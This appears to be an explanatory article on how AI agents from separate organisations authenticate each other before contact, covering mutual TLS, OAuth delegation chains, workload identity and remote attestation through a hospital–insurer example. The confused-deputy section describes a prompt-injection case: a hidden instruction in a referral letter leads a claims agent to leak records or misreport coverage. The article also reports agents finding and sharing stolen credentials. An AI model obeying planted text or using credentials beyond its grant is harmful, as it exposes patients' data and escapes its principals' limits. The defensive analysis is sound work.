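# Two-Sided Validation Before AI Systems Communicate with Outside Systems

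## What a two-sided check before contact involves

In two-sided validation, two computer systems each check evidence about the other before they open a channel, and either one can refuse. The systems belong to different organisations, so no common administrator can vouch for both. The procedure matters more as organisations deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions for a person or an organisation, such as calling software tools or sending requests. Cui (2026), in *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration*, lists supply chains, workflows that span several companies and distributed scientific research among the settings where agents increasingly have to work across organisational boundaries. In these settings, an agent may need something from a system that nobody at its own organisation has examined.

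Ordinary web connections use a one-sided check. A browser verifies that it has reached the right bank, and the bank identifies the visitor afterwards, usually by password. When there is an agent at each end, either one could be an impostor, and there may be no person watching to notice that something looks wrong.

### A hospital and an insurer

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's scheduling agent must find out whether a patient's insurer will pay for a knee operation before it books an operating theatre. The insurer runs a claims agent that answers such questions. The two agents have never communicated before.

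If the hospital's agent reaches an impostor, it hands a patient's name and diagnosis to a stranger. If the insurer's agent answers an impostor, it discloses who holds which policy, or promises payment for an operation that no hospital has planned.

A domain is a set of systems under one organisation's administration and rules, so the hospital is one domain and the insurer another. Each agent's counterpart is the system on the other side. Authentication means establishing that a counterpart has the identity it claims, here that the system answering at the insurer's address belongs to the insurer. Authorisation means establishing that an authenticated party may perform a given action. A party can easily be authenticated without being authorised. For example, the insurer may be sure that it is dealing with the hospital and still have no reason to answer questions about a policyholder who has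 never been a patient there.

A credential is a signed statement by an issuer about its holder, which others can verify. For example, a health regulator might sign one stating that the hospital is licensed. Delegation means that a person, organisation or agent grants limited authority to another agent. The hospital might let its scheduling agent ask about coverage and reserve theatre time, but not accept a settlement. A credential can record that grant, so the insurer doesn't have to take the agent's word for it.

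Governance constraints are the rules a domain imposes on an interaction. They cover permitted actions, data handling, limits, oversight and legal duties. For example, a hospital may require that clinical notes never leave its own systems, and an insurer may require a human to approve any promise above a certain sum.

### TLS and mutual TLS

The closest established tool to a two-sided check is a variant of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the current standard, requires server authentication but leaves client authentication optional. The client is the side that starts the connection, here the hospital's agent.

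Certificate-based TLS depends on pairs of keys. A party keeps its private key secret and signs with it, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

1. The hospital's agent sends an opening message, the ClientHello. It contains a fresh random number, the TLS versions and encryption methods the agent supports, and usually a "key share", which is the agent's contribution to a shared secret.
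2. The insurer's server chooses from those lists and replies with a ServerHello and its own key share. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, and they encrypt everything that follows. Neither yet knows who the other is, and an attacker in the middle could have set up keys with each of them.
3. The server sends its certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. It follows this with a signature over all the handshake messages so far. Anyone can copy a certificate, but only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, and a signature from an earlier handshake would not match this one.
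4. The server sends a Finished message, a keyed checksum over the whole handshake. This ties the server's identity to the secret keys and exposes any tampering with the earlier messages.
5. The hospital's agent checks the certificate, the signature and the checksum, and aborts if they fail. Otherwise it sends its own Finished message and the channel opens.

After the handshake, the hospital has reason to believe it has reached the insurer, but the insurer doesn't know who connected.

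Mutual TLS adds three messages to the handshake. The server sends the first, a CertificateRequest, before its own certificate. The client checks the server as before, then sends the other two, its own certificate and a signature over the handshake, followed by its Finished message. The server then checks what the client sent. Because the server proves its identity first, the hospital's agent shows its certificate only to a server it has already authenticated. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, assigns mutual TLS to calls between services, which is roughly the hospital's situation.

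Mutual TLS lets both sides check each other, but the server's settings determine whether a failed check of the client has any consequence. A client that has no suitable certificate sends an empty one. The standard lets the server either abort or continue without authenticating the client, and the server has the same choice if the certificate comes from an issuer it does not trust. The server may also start sending data before the client's certificate arrives, and Rescorla points out that this data goes to an unauthenticated peer. An insurer could therefore turn on client certificates and still communicate with anonymous callers. The client cannot tell from TLS alone whether the server accepted its certificate, so the application has to report that.

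### What a certificate proves

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard for certificates, describes a certificate as a data structure that binds a public key to a subject. A certification authority (CA), an organisation that issues certificates, signs the binding and gives it a limited lifetime. The hospital's agent starts with the public keys of a limited number of CAs. If the insurer's certificate comes from another CA, the agent looks for a chain of certificates in which a CA it knows has certified the next, and so on down to the insurer. *RFC Errata* (Chen, 2019) quotes the standard's account of this procedure, whose primary goal is to verify the binding between a name and a public key.

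That is a narrow result, and it depends on how carefully the CA worked. A CA may run a technical test to confirm that a subject holds the private key, but under Cooper's profile it may also rely on the subject's own assertion. The binding can also become invalid before the certificate expires, for example when an organisation changes its name or a thief copies a key, and the CA then has to revoke the certificate. It can do this by publishing a signed list of revoked certificates every hour, day or week. With a weekly list, a verifier may go on trusting a stolen key for up to a week after somebody reports the theft. Online status checks shorten the delay, but the verifier then has to trust the service that answers them.

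Stricter vetting makes the name in a certificate more reliable but doesn't widen what the certificate covers. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) set the minimum requirements for Extended Validation certificates, which are meant to confirm the identity of whoever controls a website. To issue one, a CA investigates the organisation behind the site. An older edition, which the security company LevelBlue quotes, states that the certificates "focus only on the identity of the Subject named in the Certificate" and give no assurance that the subject obeys the law, deals honestly or is safe to do business with.

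For the hospital, then, a valid certificate shows that the system at the other end holds a key that some CA has tied to the insurer's name. It does not show whether the claims agent has authority to decide on coverage, which software it runs, what will happen to the diagnosis once it arrives, or even whether this is the patient's insurer or a different company with a similar name. The standards leave these questions open deliberately. Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of protocols that run on top of TLS, and Cooper expects some communities to supplement or replace the certificate profile where they need further authorisation or assurance.

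### The general sequence

In a fuller procedure, the TLS handshake is one part of a longer series of steps. The eight steps below are drawn from different proposals, and individual proposals merge or omit some of them.

1. Discover. The hospital's agent finds the claims agent's address and a description of what it offers, perhaps in a directory.
2. Identify. Each side authenticates the other, for instance through mutual TLS.
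3. Show authority. The hospital's agent presents a credential for its delegated power to ask about coverage. The insurer's agent presents one for its power to give an answer that binds the insurer.
4. Show configuration. Each side offers evidence of what it is running. One form is remote attestation: signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine is running.
5. Exchange constraints. Each side sends the governance constraints that bear on the request.
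6. Decide. Each side applies its own policy to what it has received, and either can stop here.
7. Open a bounded session. The channel carries only the agreed kind of request, for a fixed time.
8. Re-check or close. If the session goes on, each side confirms from time to time that the evidence still holds. Otherwise they close it and let any temporary permissions lapse.

Cui's proposal follows much of this order. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the internet protocol standards body, so it is evidence of how one designer sees the problem, not of what systems do. Its procedure for two domains has three phases. First, a discovery service returns a list of possible partners and forwards an introduction. Second, the recipient evaluates capability profiles and policy assertions for compatibility and risk. Third, the domains negotiate terms and exchange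 signed trust certificates. A domain trusted in this way can delegate named agents to work in the other, with credentials that the domains revalidate periodically and can revoke at any time.

The three phases include no step for showing configuration. The middle phase is also titled an exchange, but the message diagram shows only domain B sending a profile and policy assertions to domain A. A two-sided version would need domain A to send the same message to domain B. Otherwise, the insurer would reveal its rules to a hospital whose own rules it had never seen.

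Exchanging constraints also assumes that both sides interpret them the same way. Yuan and colleagues argue that current agent protocols can guarantee that a message is well formed without establishing that both agents mean the same thing by it. Their example is a request to book a flight to Springfield, which is well formed but doesn't specify which Springfield. A hospital and an insurer could likewise interpret "emergency treatment" differently, with more money at stake.

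Designers can easily neglect the re-check because they have good reasons to avoid repeating work. After a full handshake, a TLS server can issue a ticket that lets the client reconnect later without either side sending its certificate again. Rescorla caps the life of a ticket at seven days but notes that a server could in principle keep issuing new ones, extending the life of the keys from one old handshake indefinitely. The standard therefore recommends an overall limit that accounts for the certificate's lifetime and possible revocation. Without that limit, a scheduling agent that reconnects every morning might rely on a single check for months.

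### The opening condition

The decision in the sixth step has a compact formal statement. Let $A$ be the hospital's side and $B$ the insurer's. Write $E_A$ for the evidence that $A$ presents and $E_B$ for the evidence that $B$ presents. Let $C_A$ be the set of interactions that $A$'s governance constraints permit, and $C_B$ the same for $B$. The channel may open if and only if

$$\text{Accept}_A(E_B) \;\wedge\; \text{Accept}_B(E_A) \;\wedge\; (C_A \cap C_B \neq \varnothing)$$

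In words: $A$ accepts $B$'s evidence, $B$ accepts $A$'s evidence, and at least one interaction satisfies the constraints of both.

The sets contain interactions rather than rules, so two domains with no rule in common can still work together if some way of doing the job breaks neither domain's rules. Each interaction specifies who sends which data, for what purpose, how long the recipient keeps it and who oversees the exchange. The sets should include only interactions that would accomplish the task. Otherwise the condition would always be met, since every domain permits an exchange in which nothing happens.

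Any of the three parts can fail while the others hold. The hospital and the insurer may each accept that the other is genuine and authorised, but the insurer may require clinical notes that the hospital is not allowed to release. Ordinary TLS tests part of $\text{Accept}_A(E_B)$ but none of $\text{Accept}_B(E_A)$. It also includes a small-scale version of the intersection test, because a server must abort the handshake when the two sides share no cryptographic parameters. Comparing two organisations' rules on patient data is much harder than comparing encryption methods, which come from short public lists.

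The condition deliberately does not specify what counts as sufficient evidence, and the two sides can apply different tests. The insurer might require the hospital's licence, while the hospital requires remote attestation. The condition also leaves open who computes the intersection, which could be either party or, as in Cui's architecture, a gateway between the domains that reconciles their policies. Acceptance is a decision under a policy, so both sides can accept and both can be mistaken. The condition applies only when contact begins, and evidence that was good then may not be good a few hours later. Even sound evidence about a system does not by itself show what the system will do next.

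### Two agent protocols and five views

Two open standards for agents are relevant here. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects applications built on large language models to outside data sources and tools. In a release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its main software development kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different vendors discover one another's capabilities and delegate tasks. One aim of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let them do this without access to each other's internal state.

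People who design or study such systems fall into five groups that disagree about which of the eight steps are necessary before contact. The first holds that proof of identity and delegated authority is enough. The second also wants each side to prove what software it is running. The third considers agreement on rules the essential step and wants both sides to reach it before any data moves. The fourth wants an outside authority, rather than the two parties, to decide who may connect. The fifth holds that a system must check every action its counterpart attempts, whatever the counterpart proved before contact.

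## The view that proof of identity and delegated authority is enough

People who hold the identity view want to treat agents the way businesses treat strangers, using the identity standards that organisations already run. A shop accepts a card from someone it will never see again because a bank backs the card. A factory ships parts against a purchase order once it knows which company is buying and how much the clerk who signed may spend. Neither seller needs to know how the buyer reaches decisions, as long as it knows who is acting, for whom and within what limits. If those facts are on record, somebody can later work out who should bear a loss.

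Much of the argument for this view relies on liability. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocol standards, and calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent overspends on a trip, a record of who took part and what authority each had helps to settle who pays. The law already has rules for people who act through representatives, but Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that lawmakers wrote them with estate agents and other humans in mind.

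A practical argument also favors existing identity systems. Any scheme for agents must issue credentials, let them expire and withdraw them early. Existing systems have been tested on these problems for years, and a new scheme would have to solve them again.

### How an OAuth token carries authority

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens where you choose whether to let one app read your data in another. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller could hand over her airline password, but then the calendar service could also cancel her flights. With OAuth, the service instead gets an access token, a string of data that represents a limited permission.

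Suppose the patient who needs the knee operation has an online account with her insurer. The hospital's scheduling agent could get permission to check her coverage as follows.

1. The hospital registers the agent with the insurer's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The agent sends the patient to that server with a request for a scope, which is a label for a class of actions. Here the scope might be `coverage:read`.
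3. The patient logs in with the insurer and approves the request. The agent never sees her password.
4. The server returns a one-time code through her browser, and the agent trades the code for an access token.
5. The agent attaches the token to each question. The insurer's claims system checks that the token is genuine, current, intended for this system and broad enough for the question. It refuses if any of these checks fails.

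OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, adds an ID token with information about the person who logged in.

Scopes grant access in broad categories. A token for `coverage:read` might expose coverage details for every treatment on the patient's policy when the hospital only needs those for her knee. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an agent request narrower access, such as to coverage of one procedure for one patient. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, traces the extension to concern about coarse scopes in older tokens.

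### Chains of delegation

The scheduling agent might not query the insurer directly. It could pass the job to a billing contractor's agent, which could use a small agent that looks up procedure codes. The insurer would then receive a call from a program the patient has never heard of.

OAuth handles this through token exchange. An agent sends the authorisation server the token it received and a second token identifying itself. The server returns a new token that still names the patient as the person whose authority is in use, and records the agent in an "act" (actor) claim. Later exchanges can nest the previous actor inside the new one, so the last token lists every intermediary. If the server leaves out the act claim, the call looks as though the patient made it herself.

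Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) state in *AI Identity* that each hop in a safe chain must narrow the set of permitted actions. In the hospital's case, the chain might have three links.

| Link | From | To | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient | Scheduling agent | Check coverage for the knee operation; request pre-approval | Friday, 18:00 |
| 2 | Scheduling agent | Contractor's agent | Check coverage for the knee operation | Tuesday, 12:00 |
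| 3 | Contractor's agent | Code-lookup agent | Check coverage for one procedure code | Tuesday, 10:15 |

Let $S_0$ be everything the patient may do with her policy, and let $S_i$ be the permissions that link $i$ grants. The rule is

$$S_3 \subseteq S_2 \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0$$

Each link must also expire no later than the one before it. To verify the chain, the insurer checks the signature on every link, checks that whoever granted it was the recipient of the previous link, and compares the permissions.

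Suppose the contractor's agent, by mistake or because someone has hijacked it, also gives the code-lookup agent the power to request pre-approval. The contractor's agent never had that power, so the insurer refuses. The insurer could reach the same result by honouring only the permissions that appear in every link, $S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3$. If the patient withdraws her permission on Tuesday morning, the whole chain fails, provided the insurer checks for withdrawals before it answers.

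Token exchange does not guarantee any of this. Under the standard, the server that issues the new token sets its scope, so permissions shrink only if the server's operator has configured it to reduce them. The standard also treats earlier actors in the nested list as background information and bases access decisions on the patient and the current caller. The exchange also needs a server that every party trusts, which three separate companies may not have.

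Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single hop well but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain. A2A leaves authorisation to other protocols, so the identity of the person who started the chain can be lost. To address this, NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying the authorisation context through a series of calls so that permissions narrow as they are passed on. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes adding chain validation to OpenID Connect, though this is one person's design.

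### Identifying the program that is calling

A token shows what authority a caller has but may reveal little about which program is using it. Flanagan describes a discussion at the IETF about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The difference matters if the hospital runs forty copies of the scheduling agent and an intruder takes over one, because the hospital will want to cut off that copy and leave the others working.

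Workload identity identifies a running instance of a program. The best-known system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). When a program starts, it requests a credential from a local identity service. The service inspects the program from outside and checks details such as its host and account against a list the operator has registered. If they match, the service issues a short-lived certificate or signed token. The program gets a new one before the old one expires, so nobody has to leave a permanent password in a configuration file. The IETF's WIMSE working group (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is developing standards for workloads whose calls cross several systems.

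As Otsuka and colleagues put it, workload identity authenticates the container and not the content. A stranger who slips new instructions into the agent's input changes what the agent does without changing anything the identity service examined. The insurer also relies on the hospital's own service to examine the program properly.

Workload identity does have the advantage of working the same way in both directions when organisations communicate. Once the hospital and the insurer have exchanged the public keys of their identity services, the scheduling agent and the claims agent can each present a workload certificate during mutual TLS.

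### Verifiable credentials

With OpenID Connect, a service usually relies on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. Verifiable credentials, which use a standard format, remove that dependence because the issuer can be offline when a credential is presented and checked. The holder presents the credential directly to the verifier, which checks the issuer's signature and, if the credential is tied to a key, asks the holder to sign a fresh challenge with that key.

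The insurer could therefore verify the hospital's licence and the scheduling agent's delegation without calling the regulator or the hospital. It would still need a list of regulators it recognises and a way to learn whether a licence has lapsed since the regulator signed it.

South and colleagues see verifiable credentials as an alternative or a supplement to OpenID Connect. The credentials let holders disclose only the claims that an interaction requires, which reduces the tracking that a central provider makes possible. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens and for restricting each one to a particular recipient, and verifiable credentials need extra work to match it at scale. South and colleagues favour combining the two, for instance by embedding a detailed credential in an ordinary token for the agent.

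### Designs made for agents

South and colleagues build their framework from three tokens. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, which issues an ID token. The user then registers the agent, which receives an Agent-ID token containing a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for instance by including their hashes, and specifies what the agent may do and when that permission expires. A service that trusts the provider can verify all three tokens before it grants access.

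An example in the paper by South and colleagues shows why the description of the agent could matter. A doctor's diagnostic agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The agent can only read text, but the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If the agent's token had recorded the limitation, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

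Writing down the limits is the hardest part, because people give agents instructions in ordinary language, and "don't touch anything sensitive" has no exact meaning that a server can enforce. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the instruction into structured rules about files, databases or web addresses, and that the user correct and approve the rules before conventional software enforces them. The scheme depends on either accurate translation or careful review by users, and the paper leaves open how reliably a model translates the instructions.

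x401, from the identity company Proof, starts from the service's side. A service states what proof it wants, such as verified identity, age or authority to sign for an organisation. The agent presents a credential and an authorisation, and the service verifies the issuer, the claim, the scope and the action. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* follows the company's own account of the launch, so it is good evidence of what Proof intends and weak evidence of how well the protocol works. Any conforming issuer can supply credentials, and each service chooses which issuers it accepts. This avoids a single identity provider, but an agent may then hold a valid credential that the service in front of it doesn't recognise.

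Payments raise a narrower problem, because a merchant wants to know that the customer agreed to this particular purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present, she signs the final basket. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs the conditions in advance, such as running shoes in her size for under $120 before Saturday. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent likewise links a user's signed instruction to the agent's purchase, so the parties to a dispute can compare the two. Changing the price limit after signing would invalidate the signature.

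A signature proves that someone or something used the key. At the conference Biometric Update covered, Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov said that a passkey or password alone can't show whether a human or the agent gave the approval. iProov sells face checks, so he has an interest in saying this, but the point is fair wherever the agent can operate the device that holds the key.

### What the service proves in return

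These designs tell a service a good deal about an agent. Most give the agent far less about the service.

| Design | What the service can verify | What the agent can verify |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | The permission, its scope and, with extensions, the chain of callers | The service's name, through ordinary TLS |
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Which workload is calling | Which workload is answering, if both sides present credentials |
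| Verifiable credentials | Any claim from an issuer it accepts | The same, if the agent asks and the service has credentials to show |
| South and colleagues | The user, the agent and the delegation | The service's name, unless the other side is also an agent with its own tokens |
| x401 | The issuer, claim, scope and action | The service's name, through ordinary TLS |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The user's signed instructions | In AP2, the merchant's signature on the basket |

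Services carry much of the risk when a stranger asks for data or goods, so they have reason to want agents to prove their identity and authority. But an agent can be deceived too, because a fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for a domain name that resembles an insurer's.

South and colleagues use a hospital agent and an insurance agent to illustrate why agents must authenticate each other, yet all three of their tokens describe a user and the agent that works for that user. Covering the insurer would require its claims agent to present a second set of tokens, including a delegation from someone with the power to bind the company. The token formats allow this, but the designers would need to make it a required step, and the hospital's agent would need a rule to stop when the insurer's tokens are missing.

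### How far existing standards reach

The US government has asked for public comment on whether to extend or replace these standards. In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which invited comments on a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. About 650 people and organisations replied by email, most of them attaching dozens of pages.

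Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at the conference Biometric Update covered that respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve or start afresh, and that more of them favoured evolution. He gave no figures in the published account. Beaudet and Rufrano describe one response in favour of evolution, from the Digital Chamber, an industry association, which said that the building blocks exist and the project should extend them. The majority for evolution probably partly reflects who replies to a NIST paper about identity standards, since many of those people will have spent years building products on them.

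NIST leans towards extending current standards. In October it published ten design tenets for agent identity, including that agents should have their own identities and only minimal, temporary access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the agency acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet.

The case for replacement rests on how agents differ from people. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can copy the model, that it can give different outputs for the same input, and that it may remember nothing between sessions. They conclude that designers must work from first principles. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that a group at the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, set out to extend its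 framework for human identity risks but decided that agents needed a separate one.

These differences are real, but they don't all count against the identity view. A company can authorise a purchasing clerk without being able to predict what the clerk will do, and it can give every copy of an agent a separate short-lived credential. Otsuka and colleagues' ratings of current standards also suggest a milder conclusion than the one they draw, namely that delegation needs substantial repairs but authentication can stay largely as it is. They classify SPIFFE and WIMSE as available for production use, and OAuth as a partial solution that lacks multi-hop delegation.

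Public identity systems have a similar weakness. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* covers a November 2026 webinar in which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank graded how well a government service can use existing infrastructure to answer its questions about an agent.

| Question | Grade |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving the action? | Strong |
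| On whose behalf does the agent act? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this specific action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

The grades are one specialist's broad assessment, and countries differ. Still, the pattern matters because the identity view depends on good answers to all four questions. States have spent decades working on the one that scores well. For the others, Eichholtzer distinguished between representation (the basis for acting for someone else), a mandate (a defined grant of authority) and delegation (passing that authority on). She wants every grant to record who gave it, who acts under it, what it permits, whether it is still valid and whether the holder may delegate further.

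A service could hold those records itself, accept a signed credential, or query an official source. Online services in Finland already query an official source, Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, to check in real time whether one person may act for another or for an organisation. So the missing pieces can be built, at least in a country with good registers.

### Stolen keys, shared logins and the confused deputy

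A copied credential does not show who is using it. Many agents carry API keys, which are fixed strings that give access to anyone who presents them. Ordinary OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens and have the same weakness. NIST finds such secrets unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents can also steal credentials. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update.

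Defenders of the identity view reply that better credentials already exist. Short-lived tokens give a thief less time to use them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key. The agent signs a small statement for each request, giving the time, method and address, and the service checks the signature against the key named in the token. This stops a thief who finds only the token in a log, but probably not one who controls the agent's machine, because the agent will sign for them.

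Shared logins are more common and harder to eliminate. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When an agent borrows an employee's login, the service identifies it as the employee, so nobody can tell from the log which of them deleted a file. The remedy is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

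A company can require its own staff to use agents that prove their identity and delegated authority, but an online shop can't require this of customers and may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using her password. NIST says work on consumer credentials for agents is at an early stage, and that the secure option will also have to be the easy one. Asking users to approve each step isn't a good substitute, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. The systems this view depends on therefore mostly don't exist yet for consumer agents.

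The confused deputy problem is more serious, because it can occur even when every credential is genuine. A deputy is a program that acts for others with authority of its own. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user who lacked that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

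Language models make such deputies easier to confuse because they take in instructions and data as the same kind of text. Suppose a fraudster sends the hospital a referral letter containing a hidden instruction to send the records of every patient with the same surname. The scheduling agent forwards the letter, and the claims agent follows the instruction. Both agents are authenticated and authorized to discuss claims. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that confused deputy problems apply directly to agents, and that excessive privileges are more dangerous in systems that work faster and at greater scale than people.

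The best reply is to stop the deputy from using its own broad authority. If the claims agent must query the insurer's database with a token limited to this patient and this procedure, the hidden request fails even if the agent tries to carry it out. South and colleagues defend structured limits on resources because they still apply when someone has tricked the model. According to Biometric Update, NIST's tenets call for delegation, least privilege, separation of policy from the agent's own choices, and deterministic rules for access decisions.

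That reply works, but it changes the view it defends, because the insurer now has to keep checking after the channel opens. Delegation and least privilege can be settled before contact, but a deterministic access decision takes place each time the agent asks for something. Narrow tokens also can't prevent misuse inside their limits. If the hidden line tells the claims agent to report that the policy covers the knee operation when it doesn't, the agent can do so using only records it may already read, and the hospital receives a false answer from a counterpart with valid identity and authority.

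## The view that each side should prove what software it is running

An agent can keep its credentials after its owner changes the software it runs. Suppose the insurer tests its claims agent for six months and then replaces the language model with a cheaper one. The agent still presents the same certificate, signs with the same key and has the same authority to answer questions about coverage. If the new model misreads exclusions that the old one handled correctly, the hospital won't be able to tell from the credentials that anything has changed. New instructions or a new tool would be just as hard to notice.

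People who hold the configuration view therefore want each side to prove which software it is running before the channel opens. Otsuka and colleagues supply part of the argument by distinguishing a model from an agent. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. An agent also has a system prompt (its standing instructions), tools and credentials, all of which can change while the weights stay the same. They say most identity-related vulnerabilities arise at the agent level. A published model card describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description.

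The identity view relies heavily on liability, which only helps after a loss. A court can make the insurer pay for a cancelled operation, but it can't make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Audits also have a weakness, since a regulator's approval of the claims agent helps the hospital little unless the hospital can tell that the approved version is the one answering.

### How remote attestation works

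In *RFC 9334*, published by the IETF in January 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define a common set of roles for remote attestation. The document describes an architecture and leaves the message formats to other standards. In one of its examples, a healthcare system sends patient records to a machine only after confirming that the machine is in a good state.

The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier assesses the evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide what to do. When the hospital checks the insurer, the machine running the claims agent is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital can also act as the verifier or use a specialist service.

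The main evidence is a measurement, usually a hash of the software. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing one character in the file produces a different hash. Software can't credibly measure itself, because a tampered program could report the hash of the original. Each layer of the machine therefore measures the next one before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and so on up to the agent. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to trust whoever made it. Many designs run the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

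A check of the insurer could run as follows.

1. The insurer's machine measures the claims agent as it loads and stores the hash where the agent can't alter it.
2. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
3. The machine signs a report containing the hash and the nonce. It uses an attestation key that the agent itself can't reach.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer. It confirms that the nonce is the one the hospital sent and compares the hash with its reference values, which are the hashes of approved software.
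5. The hospital receives the result and applies its own policy.

Let $\sigma$ be the signature, $n$ the nonce the hospital sent, $n'$ the nonce in the report, $m$ the measurement and $R$ the set of reference values. In its simplest form, the verifier accepts if and only if

$$\text{Valid}(\sigma) \;\wedge\; (n' = n) \;\wedge\; (m \in R)$$

The nonce prevents the insurer from replaying a report that it signed before the weekend swap, but it doesn't show when the machine measured its software. If a server measures its software at start-up on Monday, an intruder alters the running program on Wednesday, and the server signs a report on Thursday, the report may look normal. The machine's state can also change immediately after it signs.

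In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the insurer obtains a signed result from a verifier in advance and shows it to any hospital that asks, so the hospital doesn't have to send evidence to a verifier every time. In the background-check model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it has chosen. The passport model saves repeated work when thousands of hospitals contact the same insurer, but the result may be older than a hospital would like.

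Attestation also doesn't replace authentication. A fraudster who obtained a copy of the insurer's software could run it on suitable hardware and produce a valid report, so the hospital still needs a certificate showing whose machine it has reached. The report must also be tied to the key that protects the channel. Otherwise an impostor could forward a genuine report from the insurer's machine and read the patient's diagnosis on a different machine.

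### Making the check mutual

The obvious way to make attestation two-sided is to run it once in each direction. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this, but one side must usually show its evidence before it trusts the other, so it matters which side goes first.

In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) design a way for agents to check each other using a signed credential called an Agent Identity Card. A central or federated registry issues the card, which combines four facts about the agent.

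| Part of the card | What it records | How the registry checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer's signing key | Confirms that the developer has enrolled |
| Code | A hash of the agent's code or container image | Checks the hash when it issues the card |
| Operator | The person who set up the agent | Links the card to a login with an identity provider |
| Deployment | The organisation, environment and region | Records them when it issues the card |

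The combination is meant to limit the damage from a single theft. Someone who steals the operator's login can't use it to claim a different developer or register different code, because the registry checks each of those separately. The card also contains the agent's public key and the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use.

When the hospital's agent contacts the insurer's, each side has a component called a kernel that holds the private key and signs on the agent's behalf. A hijacked agent can request signatures but can't copy the key. The hospital's kernel first checks both cards for valid signatures, expiry and revocation. It then generates a nonce that expires after 60 seconds, signs it, and sends the nonce and signature to the insurer. The insurer's kernel verifies the signature against the hospital's card, then generates and signs its own nonce. Once the hospital's kernel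 has verified that signature, the two kernels issue tokens for a time-limited session.

The session's permissions come from an intersection. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the maximum permissions on the two cards, and let $S_{\text{policy}}$ be what the responding agent's own policy allows this caller. Then

$$S_{\text{session}} = S_{\text{policy}} \cap S_A \cap S_B$$

Suppose the hospital's card lists `coverage.query`, `preapproval.request` and `theatre.reserve`, while the insurer's lists `coverage.query`, `preapproval.request` and `claim.settle`. Both cards include the first two. If the insurer's policy limits new hospitals to coverage questions, the session permits only `coverage.query`. A mistake in that policy could allow pre-approval requests, but it could never add `claim.settle`, because the hospital's card doesn't include it.

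The formula works in this example because both cards describe joint actions, but it works badly for powers that only one side should have. The hospital contacts the insurer because the insurer can read its own policy database and the hospital can't, and an intersection would remove that permission from the session. Designers would need a shared vocabulary of interactions and would have to keep each side's internal powers out of the calculation.

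The handshake also gives the two sides unequal choices. The responding agent can require a trusted developer or a minimum level of identity checking. The agent that starts the contact can filter candidates by such criteria when it searches a registry, but it has no equivalent step for applying its own policy once contact begins.

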